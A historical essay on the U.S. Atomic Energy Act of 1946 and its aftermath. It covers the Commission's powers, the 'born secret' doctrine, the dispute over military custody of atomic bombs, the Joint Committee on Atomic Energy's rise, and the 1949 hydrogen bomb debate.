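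The conference dropped the House's provision for a military commissioner but kept the new controls on information, which reflected suspicion of foreigners. These controls cut off even Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists and technology to the Manhattan Project. Their governments believed they had been promised a continuing share in the results.

They had good grounds for this. In 1943 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, signed the secret Quebec Agreement on atomic cooperation. A second secret agreement, signed at Hyde Park, New York, in 1944, extended that cooperation beyond the war. The Senate had never seen the Quebec Agreement, which was an executive agreement, a commitment a President makes without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. The American copy of the Hyde Park agreement was lost among Roosevelt's papers after his death, and when British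 officials mentioned the agreement, their American counterparts did not know what they meant.

McMahon's committee had brought Groves and the Secretary of State into a closed session in February, where it could question them about Soviet spies. Its members had studied atomic energy for months, but they had never heard of the agreement under which Britain had joined the project, so they could not ask about it and wrote the law without seeing its terms.

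In 1952 McMahon told Churchill, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." He may have been exaggerating out of courtesy, since Churchill had signed it. The pressure for secrecy in 1946 was strong, the most damaging spy Groves had named was British, and Congress would still have wanted a civilian commission. It is easier to believe that if senators had known of the agreements, they could have written an exception for Britain and Canada, or at least have broken with them knowingly.

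The British resented the law, and it helped push them into building a bomb of their own. They already had nuclear weapons when Congress changed the rules in 1958 and the two countries began to share nuclear research again.

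## What did the 1946 Act put in place?

The U.S. Congress declared in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would change society, and that any law on the subject would need revision "from time to time". Congress wanted atomic energy to raise living standards, strengthen private competition and promote world peace, but it ranked all of these goals below "the common defense and security".

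### The commissioners and their staff

The Act put the program under five commissioners, who could not hold any other job. The President chose them, subject to Senate confirmation, and named one as chairman. The chairman earned $17,500 a year and the others $15,000.

An older rule kept serving military officers off the commission, although the Act's clauses on the commissioners do not use the word "civilian". Truman (1946), in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, traced the principle to statutes dating from 1870. The Act exempted only one official from this rule, the director of a division for military work.

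The Act gave Truman less power to dismiss commissioners than McMahon's original bill would have. The grounds for removal were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that the same words stopped a President from firing a commissioner over policy. The Court had relied on that agency's semi-judicial work, so a President might have argued that the ruling did not cover an agency that made bombs. Limits on removal are one suggested reason Truman turned against the May-Johnson bill, yet the Act he signed also had them. Either they were not his main worry, or he thought the Act's other provisions made up for them.

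Under one of those provisions, all five of the first commissioners' terms ended in August 1948, two years after the Act became law, so the whole Commission could be replaced at once. From 1949 one term would end each year, so a new President would usually inherit a majority that someone else had appointed.

A general manager worked under the commissioners and did whatever executive work they assigned. This post was much weaker than the administrator's job Groves had wanted. But the President appointed the general manager, with the Senate's consent, and the commissioners could only recommend a candidate or a dismissal.

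The Commission had four divisions: Research, Production, Engineering and Military Application. The commissioners picked the directors, but the director of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. He kept his rank and military pay, and the Commission topped up that pay to the $14,000 the other directors earned.

### Advice from soldiers and scientists

The armed forces also had the Military Liaison Committee. The Secretaries of War and the Navy set its size and chose its members. The Commission had to consult it on every matter that the committee considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs, the supply of material for military research, and secrecy about weapons. The Commission therefore could not avoid consultation by calling a question civilian. The Commission and the committee had to keep each other fully informed.

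If the committee thought that something the Commission did, planned or failed to do would harm the armed forces' ability to carry out their duties, it could complain to the two Secretaries. If either agreed, he could take the complaint to the President, whose decision was final. Congress gave the Commission no matching procedure for complaints about the Army or Navy.

The Act gave scientists a General Advisory Committee of nine members, whom the President appointed "from civilian life" for six-year terms. They advised on scientific and technical matters, met at least four times a year, and received $50 a day. They had no right to information and no right of appeal, so their influence would depend on their reputations and on whether the commissioners wanted to listen.

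### The government monopoly

The Commission owned all fissionable material in the United States, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else it judged capable of releasing large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. If it added a substance to this definition, it took ownership of all of it and had to compensate the previous owners. It also owned every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private ownership of such a plant became a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or by death if a jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the country.

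Private firms could still operate the government's plants under contract, as they had during the war. Universities could borrow fissionable material for research, but never enough for a weapon. Landowners could keep uranium ore in the ground but needed a license to sell it once it was mined. The government reserved the uranium on public land for itself.

In practice, the Act prevented private companies from owning a normal nuclear power station, however safe its design. It barred civilian licenses for almost any activity that produced fissionable material in the process, and a reactor fueled with ordinary or lightly enriched uranium makes plutonium as it runs. Before licensing any new civilian use, the Commission also had to report on its likely social, economic and international effects. The President would send the report to Congress, which then had ninety days in session to pass a law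 against the use.

The Act banned patents on atomic weapons and on producing fissionable material, and anyone who invented something useful in either field had to describe it to the Commission, generally within sixty days. The Commission could open any patent essential to civilian atomic energy to all licensed users for a reasonable royalty. A board of Commission employees heard claims for royalties and compensation, and a dissatisfied inventor could go to a federal appeals court.

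Section 9, which dealt with the Army's property, required the President to transfer to the Commission all fissionable material, "all atomic weapons and parts thereof", and the plants, contracts, patents and technical information. He could decide whether to hand over anything else the Manhattan Project held. The section set no deadline for the transfers.

### Information that was "born secret"

The Act created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but information in these fields was secret from the moment it existed and stayed secret until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers and historians later called this the "born secret" doctrine.

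Under the 1946 Act, if a chemist with no government money and no contact with the Manhattan Project had worked out a cheaper way to enrich uranium, the chemist's notes would have been Restricted Data before any official had seen them. Because the classification was automatic, a civil servant could not have made the notes secret by mistake or forgotten to do so.

Disclosing Restricted Data was a crime under the Act only if the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe the information would be used that way. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison for having "reason to believe" and twenty for intent, but a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death if the offender had meant to injure the United States. The maximum in the May-Johnson bill had been ten years. The Commission could also ask a court to forbid a violation before it happened.

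Courts have not settled whether the government may suppress information that a private citizen has worked out independently. In 1979, under a later Act that kept the concept of Restricted Data, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

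The Commission's employees, and contractors' staff with access to Restricted Data, had to pass a check in which the Federal Bureau of Investigation reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty." Veterans of the Manhattan Project could keep working while the Bureau completed their checks.

Congress also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. Treaties could override the Act, as could international agreements that Congress approved after the Act passed. The secret wartime agreements with Britain were neither, so the British were not exempt.

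### Section 15 and the power of Congress

The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. It chose its own chairman, hired its own experts and could compel witnesses to testify and produce documents. Every bill in either chamber that was mainly about atomic energy had to go to the Joint Committee, so the two Military Affairs committees lost jurisdiction over the subject.

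The most unusual clause required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so members did not have to suspect something and ask, as Engel had done in 1945. Congress as a whole got a report each January and July, with no rule about how detailed it had to be.

The duty to inform the Joint Committee applied to the Commission, not to the armed forces or the President. If the military took possession of bombs, section 15 did not require it to tell the committee what it did with them.

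| | May-Johnson bill | S. 1717 as introduced | The 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nine part-time commissioners under whom a full-time administrator and deputy ran the program | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners and a general manager |
| Military role | Serving officers could be commissioners, administrator or deputy | No serving officers as commissioners; weapons in civilian custody | No serving officers as commissioners; an officer headed Military Application; the Military Liaison Committee could appeal |
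| Presidential removal | Limited | President could dismiss commissioners | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Secrecy | Commission wrote the rules; up to ten years in prison | Basic science could circulate freely | Restricted Data secret until released; death penalty possible |
| Congressional oversight | No special committee | No joint committee | Joint Committee of eighteen; reports to Congress twice a year |

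The Act was closer to S. 1717 on who ran the program and closer to the May-Johnson bill on secrecy and removal. It went further than either bill on oversight.

### Following one year's bombs through the Act

Section 4 of the 1946 Act required the President to decide, at least once a year, how much fissionable material the Commission would produce. Under section 6, the Commission could make bombs only with his "express consent and direction", which he also had to give at least once a year. If the Army had wanted fifty new bombs in 1948 and the Commission had preferred to make thirty and spend more on research, the President would have had to settle both the number of bombs and the amount of fissionable material.

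The Commission would have had to discuss its plan with the Military Liaison Committee. If the committee objected to thirty, it could have appealed to the Secretaries, and either of them could have made the case for fifty to the President, who would have decided the final number in any event. The appeal ensured that he could hear from the military before deciding, even if the commissioners would have preferred to keep the disagreement to themselves.

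The Commission would then have made the bombs, using contractors in its own plants. Section 6 also let the President authorize the armed forces to manufacture atomic weapons, so even production could return to the military without a new law. Finished bombs stayed with the Commission unless the President ordered it to deliver them to the armed forces. He could demand any number whenever he thought national defense required it, and the Commission had no right to refuse.

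The Joint Committee's eighteen members had a right to know the number of bombs, since making them was one of the Commission's activities, but the other 513 senators and representatives did not. Because the number was information about manufacturing weapons, it was Restricted Data, and the Commission could leave it out of the January and July reports. Congress still had to appropriate the money, but section 19 authorized whatever sums the program needed, with no ceiling or expiry date, and allowed spending bills to set aside amounts that the Commission could account for with its own certificate. Congress could therefore fund the bombs without voting on how many to build.

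Section 6 of the Act creates no procedure for ordering a nuclear attack. People often cite it as the legal basis for the President's authority to launch nuclear weapons, but The President and the Bomb points out that it concerns manufacture and custody. The section is easy to misread because it refers to delivering weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary", but in context that phrase describes why the President may hand them over. Truman's control over the decision to use them still rested on his position as commander in chief and on the order he had given in August 1945.

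### What was missing

The Act set no end date for secrecy. The Commission could release information "from time to time", but it never had to review what it was keeping secret, and nothing became public automatically after a set period. An official might face an investigation for releasing too much but broke no rule by releasing nothing. The Act did state a condition for lifting the ban on sharing industrial information abroad, though Congress had to pass a resolution first.

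The Act created no separate safety regulator either. The Commission could set standards to protect health and reduce the danger of explosions, and it had to take material back from borrowers who ignored them. But it also owned the largest and most dangerous plants, where it would write and enforce rules for itself and its contractors. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* says that experts in 1946 did not see the technology as a threat to public safety and trusted good engineering to control it. That can only be part of the explanation, because the Act mentions health and explosions repeatedly. A simpler reason is that Congress had just made private nuclear industry almost impossible, so an independent regulator would have had few companies to regulate, though it could still have benefited people who lived near the government's plants.

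Section 15 gave the Joint Committee wide powers and almost no instructions. It did not specify whether the committee should meet in public, how long members should serve, or whether the chairmanship should alternate between the two chambers. Most importantly, it set no procedure for sharing secret information with the rest of Congress, so how much other members learned would depend on the practices of the committee's eighteen members. They had to report their recommendations to their own chambers, but they could recommend a bill without revealing the facts that had persuaded them.

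### Necessary monopoly or dictatorship?

The case for the monopoly began with the material, because someone who already had enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium had got past the hardest part of making a bomb. A ban on private ownership was also easier to enforce than a rule about peaceful use, since an inspector who found a private stock of plutonium did not have to work out the owner's intent. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article, describes producing and using this material as the heart of the technology, so the monopoly extended to civilian work as well.

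Truman also argued that the benefits of atomic energy were "the heritage of the people" and that strict control at home would make an international agreement easier. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities everywhere. A government that already owned its country's plants could place them under such an authority without first buying out private companies.

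Luce had called the commissioners' powers dictatorial in the House debate. In the spring, TIME had made a similar point when it described the Senate committee's bill as creating "five gods of the atomic mountain". Critics had reason to worry. The commissioners could seize uranium supplies, inspect land for ore without the owner's consent, and write safety regulations that carried prison terms. They could also decide which companies got licenses and what scientists could publish. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research center, the monopoly on nuclear power was once called an "island of socialism", although the Act promised to strengthen free competition.

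The Commission's power had limits that made "dictatorial" too strong a word. The commissioners could not make bombs without the President's consent, and they depended on Congress for money. Federal courts could review their decisions under the general law on administrative agencies. An owner who thought the Commission had offered too little for seized property could take half the offered sum at once and sue for the rest.

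These protections worked best for people who knew that the Commission had affected them. A mine owner would notice when the government took his ore, but a farmer near Hanford might never learn that a plant there had released radioactive gas. The Commission decided whether to publish figures on such releases, which could reveal how much plutonium the plant was making.

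## How much control did the military lose after 1947?

The Commission took over the atomic program at midnight on December 31, 1946, under an executive order from Truman. The Army had given up its stock of weapons during the last weeks of that year. The Commission received plants, laboratories and offices in thirteen states, on which Groves had spent more than $2 billion. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), counts more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees at the time of the transfer. The Commission itself had about a dozen staff in Washington.

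Officers went on running much of the program after the Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. Most of the government's 2,000 employees at Los Alamos were still soldiers, and Hewlett and Duncan think the program would have collapsed that month without the Army's men. The contractors stayed too. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the Commission to run its plants with its own employees, but the commissioners had decided before the handover to keep the wartime system. At Hanford, General Electric employed about 5,000 people, and the Commission had fewer than 600.

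In early 1947 the War Department put Groves on the Military Liaison Committee. He also commanded the new Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which trained military teams to handle atomic bombs. When he retired in February 1948, his wartime deputy, Kenneth Nichols, took over the Project. The services therefore had their own nuclear organization from the first day of civilian control. *Defense's Nuclear Agency* (2002), published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), traces that organization through a series of successors to today's DTRA.

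### The fight over Lilienthal

Truman chose David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Senate members of the Joint Committee opened hearings on Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners on January 27, 1947, almost four weeks after the commissioners had taken charge. Republicans had just won control of Congress for the first time since the early 1930s.

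Kenneth McKellar, a Tennessee Democrat who had quarreled with Lilienthal over jobs at the Authority, spent weeks trying to prove that Lilienthal had sheltered Communists there. Vandenberg and Millikin were more interested in the Army. They asked how often Lilienthal had consulted Groves since the transfer, and he admitted they had not met. Millikin then asked whether the Military Liaison Committee attended all the Commission's meetings, an idea that had never occurred to Lilienthal. Vandenberg said he would not accept "a single closed door to the military liaison or congressional committee", but he softened this demand the next day.

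The committee backed Lilienthal 8 to 1 on March 10, but Robert Taft, one of the most powerful Republicans in the Senate, called him too soft on communism. On the floor, Senator Homer Capehart suggested giving the program back to the Army. Taft seemed receptive, remarking that civilians had tried to build the Panama Canal and the Army had to finish it. On April 3 the Senate defeated a motion to return the nominations to committee, 52 to 38, and on April 9 it confirmed the commissioners. The motion would have passed if eight senators had switched sides, although the Senate had approved the Atomic Energy Act by voice vote ten months earlier.

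Lilienthal was in Truman's office when the news of the April 3 vote arrived. He had brought a short report on the stockpile that left the number of bombs blank, and he told Truman the number aloud. It was about thirteen, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). None of them was assembled. The civilian and military sides were about to fight over these weapons, but neither could have used them at the time, because the civilian assembly teams had broken up and the military teams had not finished their training.

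### The services ask for the bombs

The services had begun asking for the weapons in December 1946, while the Army was still handing them over to the Commission. Groves proposed that the Commission and the Secretary of Defense ask the President to transfer the entire stockpile. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them at any time. Lilienthal replied that they had no experience of storing or maintaining atomic bombs. The services had had little chance to gain any. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, notes that even the empty casings were Restricted Data, so nobody could look at one without a full FBI investigation.

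The two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the weapons were too complicated for the services to look after. Tests in the Pacific that spring had made nearly every component in the stockpile obsolete, and he expected to recall the bombs constantly for changes. Nichols answered that a weapon was reliable only if the men who would use it in battle had assembled and repaired it. He added that military personnel already operated and guarded the storage sites.

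Nichols had the stronger technical argument. Even the General Advisory Committee, whose scientists mostly wanted the Commission to keep the bombs, thought the services could learn the work in time. The commissioners still refused to join in recommending a transfer, because they thought the President should choose between civilian and military custody.

The quarrel reached Truman during the Berlin crisis. On June 24 the Soviet Union cut the last rail link to the city's western sectors, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States.

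James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, brought the request to the White House on July 21, 1948. Lilienthal's notes, published by the National Security Archive as *Meeting with the President* (1948), describe a fifteen-minute meeting that went badly for the services. One of their party complained that his men were apparently afraid of a real bomb. Royall, who had helped write the May-Johnson bill and was now Secretary of the Army, said it made no sense to spend 98 percent of the atomic energy money on weapons "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal was not neutral, and he enjoyed the scene. According to another account held by the Archive, Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

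The meeting probably did not change Truman's mind. Three weeks earlier, his aide Clark Clifford had told Lilienthal that the President was determined to keep the weapons in civilian hands. On July 24 Truman announced that custody, like the rest of the program, was among "the proper functions of the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948). He told Forrestal privately they might revisit the question after the November election.

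### What custody meant by 1949

After Truman's refusal, the Commission and the services worked on ways to move the bombs quickly in an emergency. Lilienthal had already told Forrestal that a message from the President could reach the main base in New Mexico within thirty minutes. The service chiefs ordered the Special Weapons Project to train enough people to take over the whole stockpile if Truman ever allowed it.

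In May 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to let military personnel do most of the daily work under its supervision. The Department of Defense describes one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, where the Commission had eleven employees and the services had about 500. The military personnel inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons, while the eleven civilians represented the Commission as the legal owner. The civilians would not have stopped an armed unit determined to take the bombs, but they could have made it obvious that the unit was disobeying the President.

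### How the weapons moved

The bombs could be transferred in parts because each had a removable capsule of plutonium or enriched uranium, without which the rest of the weapon could not produce a nuclear explosion. On June 14, 1950, Truman gave the services ninety bomb assemblies without capsules for training. The Korean War began eleven days later, and that summer he let the services store more assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The Commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready to be flown out.

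The capsules followed on April 6, 1951. Gordon Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, had somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, were asking for a small number of complete weapons. He called the White House, but Truman had decided to approve the request before they met. The Air Force moved the weapons to Guam in late June. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide forwarded in 1961, quotes Dean's view that this was the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve (Belk, 1961).

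In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that the Defense Department would hold all weapons stored abroad, and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". It was unclear which weapons this excluded. In June 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower released enough capsules to match the assemblies already overseas. According to Belk, the department's requests up to October 1954 would have given it about half of the stockpile.

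The Commission held on to the largest bombs the longest. In August 1955 Eisenhower let it keep custody of weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about thirty times that of the Nagasaki bomb, even when they were at military bases. Civilian custodians lived on those bases, and nobody could insert a capsule unless one of them approved and was present. The Joint Chiefs complained that this slowed their forces down. In June 1956 the Commission agreed that military officers could act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, and in 1957 it extended the arrangement to all the bases, so an officer could hold a hydrogen bomb on its behalf with no civilian custodian present.

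Eisenhower had also approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon if certain military commanders declared a defense emergency. The agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense required the services to return the weapons promptly when the emergency ended, but the same commanders, or their superiors, would decide when it was over.

In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military all the weapons, large and small, stored at its bases, and left the Commission with a reserve. According to Wellerstein, the Commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 weapons in 1953, but by 1961 the military held 90 percent of about 18,000. The Department of Defense dates the final handover to 1966 and 1967.

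None of these transfers needed a vote in Congress, because the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 both left them to the President. Wellerstein finds that civilian custody ended through many small decisions rather than a single one. He attributes them to the Cold War, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new designs with the nuclear material sealed inside, which made it harder to divide a bomb between two owners. He adds that the designers could have chosen differently if the government had cared enough about civilian custody.

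### What the Commission made

The Commission was a weapons manufacturer from the start. Lilienthal told the senators in January 1947 that its main job for the moment was to make atomic energy a weapon of war. That April the commissioners and the service secretaries recommended restricting non-weapons uses of fissionable material to essential research, and Truman agreed.

Royall's figure of 98 percent is probably too neat. He was making a case, and he must have counted nearly all plutonium and enriched uranium production as weapons spending. But that was reasonable under the April 1947 policy. By March 1948, more than ten thousand construction workers were at Hanford, where the Commission was building two more plutonium reactors.

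At first the Commission and the services planned the stockpile around what the plants could produce. In May 1949 the Military Liaison Committee sent the Commission much higher requirements, based on studies of possible targets. Lilienthal thought the numbers arbitrary. Truman ordered a review by the Defense Department, the State Department and the Commission. The draft report already favored a large increase when Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test that September. Lilienthal complained that he had seen no evidence for the conclusion. He also opposed the hydrogen bomb, which Truman decided to pursue in January 1950, and left the Commission soon afterward.

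The Korean War turned these plans into a building program. In 1950 the Commission began an expansion costing about $3 billion, more than the Army had spent on the Manhattan Project. It chose sites on the Savannah River in South Carolina for new reactors and at Paducah, Kentucky, for uranium enrichment. Du Pont, which had built Hanford during World War II, returned to build and run the Savannah River plant. The national stockpile grew from 438 weapons in mid-1951 to 12,305 in mid-1959, according to the Department of Defense.

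Even that was far below what some officers wanted. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Arthur Radford, saw no need for a major expansion of the plants. By then the services disagreed about how many weapons were enough, so the Commission did not face a single military demand.

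### Real control, or a supplier to the military?

One can argue that civilian control was real because it held in the years when it mattered most. Before August 1949, no other country could have retaliated against an atomic attack with atomic weapons, and until then the Commission held the bombs. Truman kept them with the Commission during the Berlin blockade, against the advice of his Secretary of Defense and all three services. When Lilienthal assured him that the Commission had no desire to use the weapons, he replied, "That's why I believe in a civilian Commission" (CrimeReads). Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to atomic strikes in those years could have been disastrous.

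The weak point in this argument is that Truman stopped the atomic attacks in August 1945 while the Army held the bombs, so his authority over their use did not depend on who had custody. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* makes the more modest claim that civilian custody reinforced that authority. The Commission probably contributed more to the debate. In 1948 the services had to ask for the weapons in front of five civilians who knew the subject and could tell the President why he should refuse, but by April 1951 he was deciding before he saw the Commission's chairman.

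The opposite argument is that the Cold War had turned the Commission into a supplier to the military by 1950. Hewlett and Duncan, who had full access to its files, describe an "inexorable shift" from hopes for peaceful uses toward weapons. The production record and a September 1952 rule support them. Under that rule, the Defense Department stated its requirements and the Commission proposed how to meet them. The commissioners also seem to have lost faith in civilian custody. At least one of them called it "an empty concept" during the 1951 transfer, and Belk finds no concerted effort to defend it after the spring of 1956.

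But "turned into" exaggerates the change. The 1946 Act had already put defense above every peaceful purpose, and within four months of taking over, the Commission had given weapons priority for its materials. Between 1949 and 1952 it did lose most of its influence over how many weapons the country needed and where they should be. Its peaceful work had also grown since 1947, and by 1952 included a dozen experimental or research reactors and grants to hundreds of scientists outside its own laboratories.

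Presidents also gave the military some of their own control. In 1956 Eisenhower authorized the services in advance to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States, and in 1957 he let commanders use them without his explicit approval in certain other situations. The Commission still owned the remaining bombs, but its ownership could not return those decisions to the President.

The armed forces never recovered the factories and laboratories. Their generals could ask for 151,000 warheads, but civilians still ran the agency that made them, and the President decided how many to build.

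## Did Congress as a whole regain oversight, or only eighteen members?

In 1944 perhaps seven or eight members of Congress knew they were paying for an atomic bomb. After 1946 the eighteen members of the Joint Committee had a legal right to know what the Commission was doing, and they gradually used that right to gain a share in the decisions. Most other senators and representatives still voted to fund weapons without knowing how many existed.

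Much of what historians know about the committee's methods comes from a 1961 study by Green and Rosenthal, on which the Congressional Research Service draws heavily. They called the committee "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". They also guessed that Congress got the idea from a wartime arrangement. By their account, the four chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations and Military Affairs committees had worked as an informal joint committee to approve the Manhattan Project's hidden budgets, and the secret held. If Green and Rosenthal are right, Congress enlarged this arrangement and gave it a legal basis. But Vandenberg had his own reasons for wanting a joint committee in 1945, which may be enough to explain it.

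### One committee for two chambers

Most bills go through a committee in each chamber and often a conference, and at every stage someone new can object. Atomic energy bills skipped most of these stages because the Joint Committee had sole jurisdiction. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor. Ten of its eighteen members could carry any motion, without needing separate majorities of the senators and the representatives.

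The Joint Committee then sent identical reports to both chambers, which left little to reconcile. From 1958 until 1977, only four annual authorization bills needed a conference. Both chambers drew their negotiators for those bills from the Joint Committee, so its members settled the differences among themselves.

Congressional leaders usually appointed senior members to the Joint Committee, always including some from the committees on foreign relations and the armed services. A seat did not count against the Senate's limits on committee assignments, so senators could serve without giving up another assignment, and many members stayed for years. A 1946 law allowed most standing committees four professional and six clerical staff, while the Joint Committee employed about twenty people at a time, set their pay, and could borrow more from the agencies it oversaw.

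The Joint Committee's main rivals in Congress were the appropriators. From 1951, three of its senators sat with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered the atomic energy budget. House members of the Joint Committee repeatedly asked for the same arrangement but never got it. Observers said the House appropriators regarded the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer".

### Getting in before the decision

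The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the members insisted on hearing about matters that were still pending. Legislators who learn about a contract before an agency signs it can ask for changes, rather than only complain afterward. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee exerted most of its influence by taking part in the executive's discussions rather than by passing laws.

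In 1951 Congress added a legislative veto, a power for Congress, or part of it, to block an executive action without passing a law. The Commission had to submit any proposal to exchange Restricted Data with another country to the Joint Committee, then wait thirty days while Congress was in session. Later laws required waits for certain decisions about classification, agreements with foreign governments, long-term electricity contracts and some payments to contractors. Members often got their way without using the veto, because officials who knew a proposal could fail had good reason to reach agreement with them first. The Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983, when the committee no longer existed.

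The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 closed a gap in the 1946 law by requiring the Department of Defense, which was then taking over the bombs, to keep the committee informed about its atomic work too. Other agencies had to give the committee any atomic information it requested. The committee could also classify its own papers, which helped it keep them from the rest of Congress.

The 1954 Act also replaced part of the open-ended authorization of 1946 by requiring Congress to authorize the Commission's new construction and land purchases. Congress widened this requirement in 1957 and extended it to all the Commission's activities in 1963. From 1955 the Joint Committee wrote an authorization bill every year, after questioning officials in public and closed hearings. The committee could refuse or add projects, and from 1957 it used these bills to start projects that the executive opposed.

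### From passive to dominant

Green and Rosenthal describe the committee as relatively passive from 1947 to 1949. It mostly defended the Commission, especially against the House appropriators. In one budget fight, it had to keep the Senate in session until dawn, a day before Congress was due to adjourn, to win terms the Commission could accept. Late in 1949 it began to lead, pressing a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand. From 1955 to 1958 it was in open conflict with the executive branch. By 1958 the committee had won, and it spent the next two years consolidating its position with little opposition.

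Calling the early committee "passive" is a little unfair. Its senators had questioned Lilienthal for weeks in 1947. In July 1949 most of its members opposed giving Britain more information on how to make atomic bombs, according to *U.K Canada And A-Bomb*, a news report from Washington in Papers Past. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) lists eleven members at a top-secret session on July 27 with Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the new Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson. The administration was already consulting the committee, but the committee had not yet tried to set the Commission's goals. Its members did not know the size of the stockpile, which their staff was still asking for in September 1949.

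### The push for the hydrogen bomb

On September 19, 1949, a panel of experts concluded that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The commissioners knew at once, but Truman decided when Congress would learn. He showed McMahon the evidence on September 22, and other members of the committee heard the next morning, shortly before the public. The Department of Energy's *Research*, part of Hewlett and Duncan's official history, describes the alarm in the hearing room, where someone exclaimed "My God, that must be Number Two!" when thunder sounded outside.

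Lilienthal told the committee on September 28 that the country should speed up its existing program. McMahon wanted far more, and the next day he read out a report in which William Borden, the committee's staff director, called for many more atomic bombs and a new weapon, the hydrogen bomb, carried by a nuclear-powered airplane. The hydrogen bomb, which scientists called "the Super", would use an atomic bomb to ignite heavy forms of hydrogen, and nobody yet knew whether it would work.

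McMahon and Borden had allies. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, was urging his colleagues to make a "quantum jump" in weapons. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), he said he believed his memorandum had started the debate. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had lunch with McMahon on October 10. Later that month Edward Teller, a physicist who had been interested in the idea since the war, made the case to three of the committee's members at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer, who chaired the General Advisory Committee, was concerned. He wrote to Conant that the Joint Committee had wanted "something tangible to chew on" since the Soviet test and had now found it.

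The Commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion, and eight of the nine met at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years, if scientists made a concerted effort. But none of the eight would endorse a high-priority program. There was no limit to how large such a bomb could be, and six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be built. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to renounce the weapon with it. The advisers did not object to atomic weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more work on battlefield weapons and questioned whether the country was producing enough fissionable material.

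The commissioners split over the Super. Lilienthal and two others opposed developing it at that time, while Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly first and go ahead if that failed. The commissioners sent Truman their conflicting opinions on November 9. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* records the Commission telling him that he must decide soon because the Joint Committee was "preparing to take early action".

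McMahon told Teller that the scientists' report made him sick. After touring the laboratories, he sent Truman a letter of about 5,000 words, revised from a draft by Borden. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he accused the Super's opponents of contradicting themselves by calling it uniquely destructive while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to it. By his figures, it would take 143 existing bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

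The scientists could have answered the charge of contradiction. A country does not have to destroy as large an area as its enemy can to deter an attack, and McMahon himself conceded that few Soviet cities were large enough to need a Super. He was more persuasive about the danger of waiting. American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by three years, and the scientists were now assuming that a Soviet Super might be a decade away. He also objected that Fermi and Rabi would rely on "a mere paper pledge", with no inspectors to check it.

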